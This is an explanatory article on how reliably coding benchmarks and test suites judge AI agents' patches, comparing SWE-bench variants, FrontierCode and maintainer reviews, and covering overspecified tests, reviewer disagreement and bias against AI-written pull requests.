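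The 34% is not an estimate for ordinary patches. The researchers chose constraints that a natural repair could easily break.

They also rejected constraints that prescribed an interface or a way of writing the code. For instance, an agent might learn that the old data format has to keep working, but still decide how to achieve that. This leaves more of the design to the agent than an interface list like SWE-Bench Pro's does.

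But the method works only if violating the demand has an effect that a test can detect. About half of the tasks involve how errors behave, and nearly half involve data formats or types. Going by the percentages, only 41 tasks come under "performance / structure". A filter had already removed comments about naming and formatting, and comments too vague to check, so much of what METR's maintainers meant by code quality is still untested.

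Even when a constraint is written down, its test can be overspecified. In a task from the data library pandas, the constraint is that an error message must name the unsupported data type. The test also requires the error to be a `NotImplementedError`, but the printed summary of the issue specifies only an "explicit error". A patch that raised a `ValueError` naming the data type would fail, though the full issue or the surrounding code may make the required error type clear.

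Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, had maintainers write down their demands for new tasks. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe 150 tasks with criteria that combine tests, rubrics and limits on which files may change. A patch that fails any criterion marked as a "blocker" scores zero. One task asks for a new C++ function, `LOG_WARNING()`, to print every warning in a program. For warnings of several lines, the maintainer required the first version below, but Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote the second:

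```cpp
// Required
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n"
              << "Second line\n";

// Claude Opus 4.8
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";
std::cerr << "Second line\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place. If somebody later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the second version will send only half of the warning there. A test of the program's current output can't detect this, but a rubric can. The criterion is strict, though, because the specification only requires using the function for every warning message. In a real review, the maintainer could have asked for the change in one sentence.

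Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score in June 2026, at 51.8% on all 150 tasks. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, Cognition's public leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0.

### Why the two kinds of error don't cancel out

The bugs METR's maintainers found are consistent with other evidence that SWE-bench Verified's tests are too weak. *SWE-ABS* strengthened the tests and rejected 19.78% of the patches that had passed the original ones. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it down to fifth place. Two of the researchers read 100 of the rejected patches and judged that 47 failed because of faulty logic and 35 because the fix was incomplete.

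Some of the rejected patches may be acceptable. In 53 of the 500 tasks, the new tests at first required details of the gold patch, and the researchers corrected them before computing these results. Other tests are debatable. One Django task involves passing a database password to another program through an environment variable, which has to be text. The stronger test uses a password that isn't text, such as a number, and 25 patches fail because they don't convert it to text. The issue, as the paper summarises it, doesn't mention such passwords. A reviewer could call the patches incomplete or the test overspecified.

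*Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes an audit called PatchDiff that had the same difficulty. It compared 877 passing patches with the gold patches on newly generated inputs and found suspicious differences in 260. Researchers inspected 77 of these and judged 22 wrong and four correct, but couldn't decide about the other 51.

It's tempting to subtract one kind of error from the other. On SWE-bench Verified, the stronger tests lowered scores by 14.6 points on average, and Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests raised them by 6.6 to 12 points, so the original scores might seem only slightly too high. But the errors affect different patches, and may affect some agents more than others. Suppose two agents attempt 100 tasks:

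| | Tasks really solved | Correct patches rejected | Wrong patches accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 70 | 10 | 0 | 60 |
| Agent B | 50 | 0 | 10 | 60 |

The benchmark gives the same score to an agent that solved 70 tasks and one that solved 50. Its errors cancel out only on average, since the mean score and the mean number of solved tasks are both 60.

Both adjustments are also least reliable where the specification is unclear, so their uncertainties overlap. The tests for a single task can be too strict in one respect and too weak in another. In its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI found that engineers often gave a task more than one label. To get a corrected score, someone has to judge each disputed patch individually.

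METR avoided the problem by assuming that maintainers would refuse every patch that failed the tests. As a check, the maintainers reviewed the 31 failing patches, which covered 27 tasks, and found a valid patch in only one task. This seems to conflict with the evidence that overspecified tests are widespread, but 27 tasks are too few to settle the matter. Even if METR had chosen them at random, which it didn't, the true share of tasks with a wrongly rejected patch could be as high as 19%. Maintainers may also refuse a patch for poor code even when the test that rejected it was unfair.

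### How far to trust the reviewers

Reviewers disagree about correctness as well as style. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* cites a study in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five developers on each patch. All five agreed on only 118. In METR's study, the gap between test results and maintainers' decisions was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the difference between them may be due to the reviewers as much as the patches. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks that normally run on a pull request.

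A maintainer may also object to a patch because an agent wrote it. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) examined pull requests that maintainers marked as low-quality AI output. Maintainers closed most of these without comment, and the reasons they did give ranged from failed builds to simply looking AI-generated. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers were less willing to accept AI-written changes without further explanation, even when the changes passed automatic checks. The drop was largest for refactorings that preserve behaviour, where 146 respondents rated the AI-written change lower and 21 rated it higher. METR reduced this bias by hiding who wrote each patch, though maintainers could still have recognised some agent-written patches by the agents' habits.

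Human review is also expensive. The maintainers who built FrontierCode spent more than 40 hours on each task, over 6,000 hours in total. They can apply the resulting criteria to any number of patches, whereas METR would have to pay reviewers again for every new model.

METR's agents had only one attempt, while a human contributor would normally revise the patch after reading the reviewer's comments. METR therefore doesn't treat the rejections as a limit on what the models can do, and it expects that better instructions would fix many of the problems. SWE-Gate's results partly fit this expectation. When GPT-5.5 knew the constraint in advance, its rate of passing both tests rose from 41.3% to 52.8%. Neither study tested whether agents could revise a patch after a review.

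It's also unclear how fast acceptance rates are rising. METR found that they rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only models that were the best at their release. The forum post *Are LLMs not getting better?* argues that a flat line fits METR's acceptance rates better than a rising one. Five models are too few to support either line well, and commenters pointed out that the study doesn't include the stronger models that came later.

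For those newer models, there are at least reports from individual maintainers. Miguel de Icaza, who maintains the terminal library SwiftTerm, estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he receives now involve AI. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he writes that AI-written fixes went from "flat-out wrong" to roughly right over the past year. But he describes contributors who paste his review comments into a chatbot and send back whatever it produces, without looking at the code themselves.
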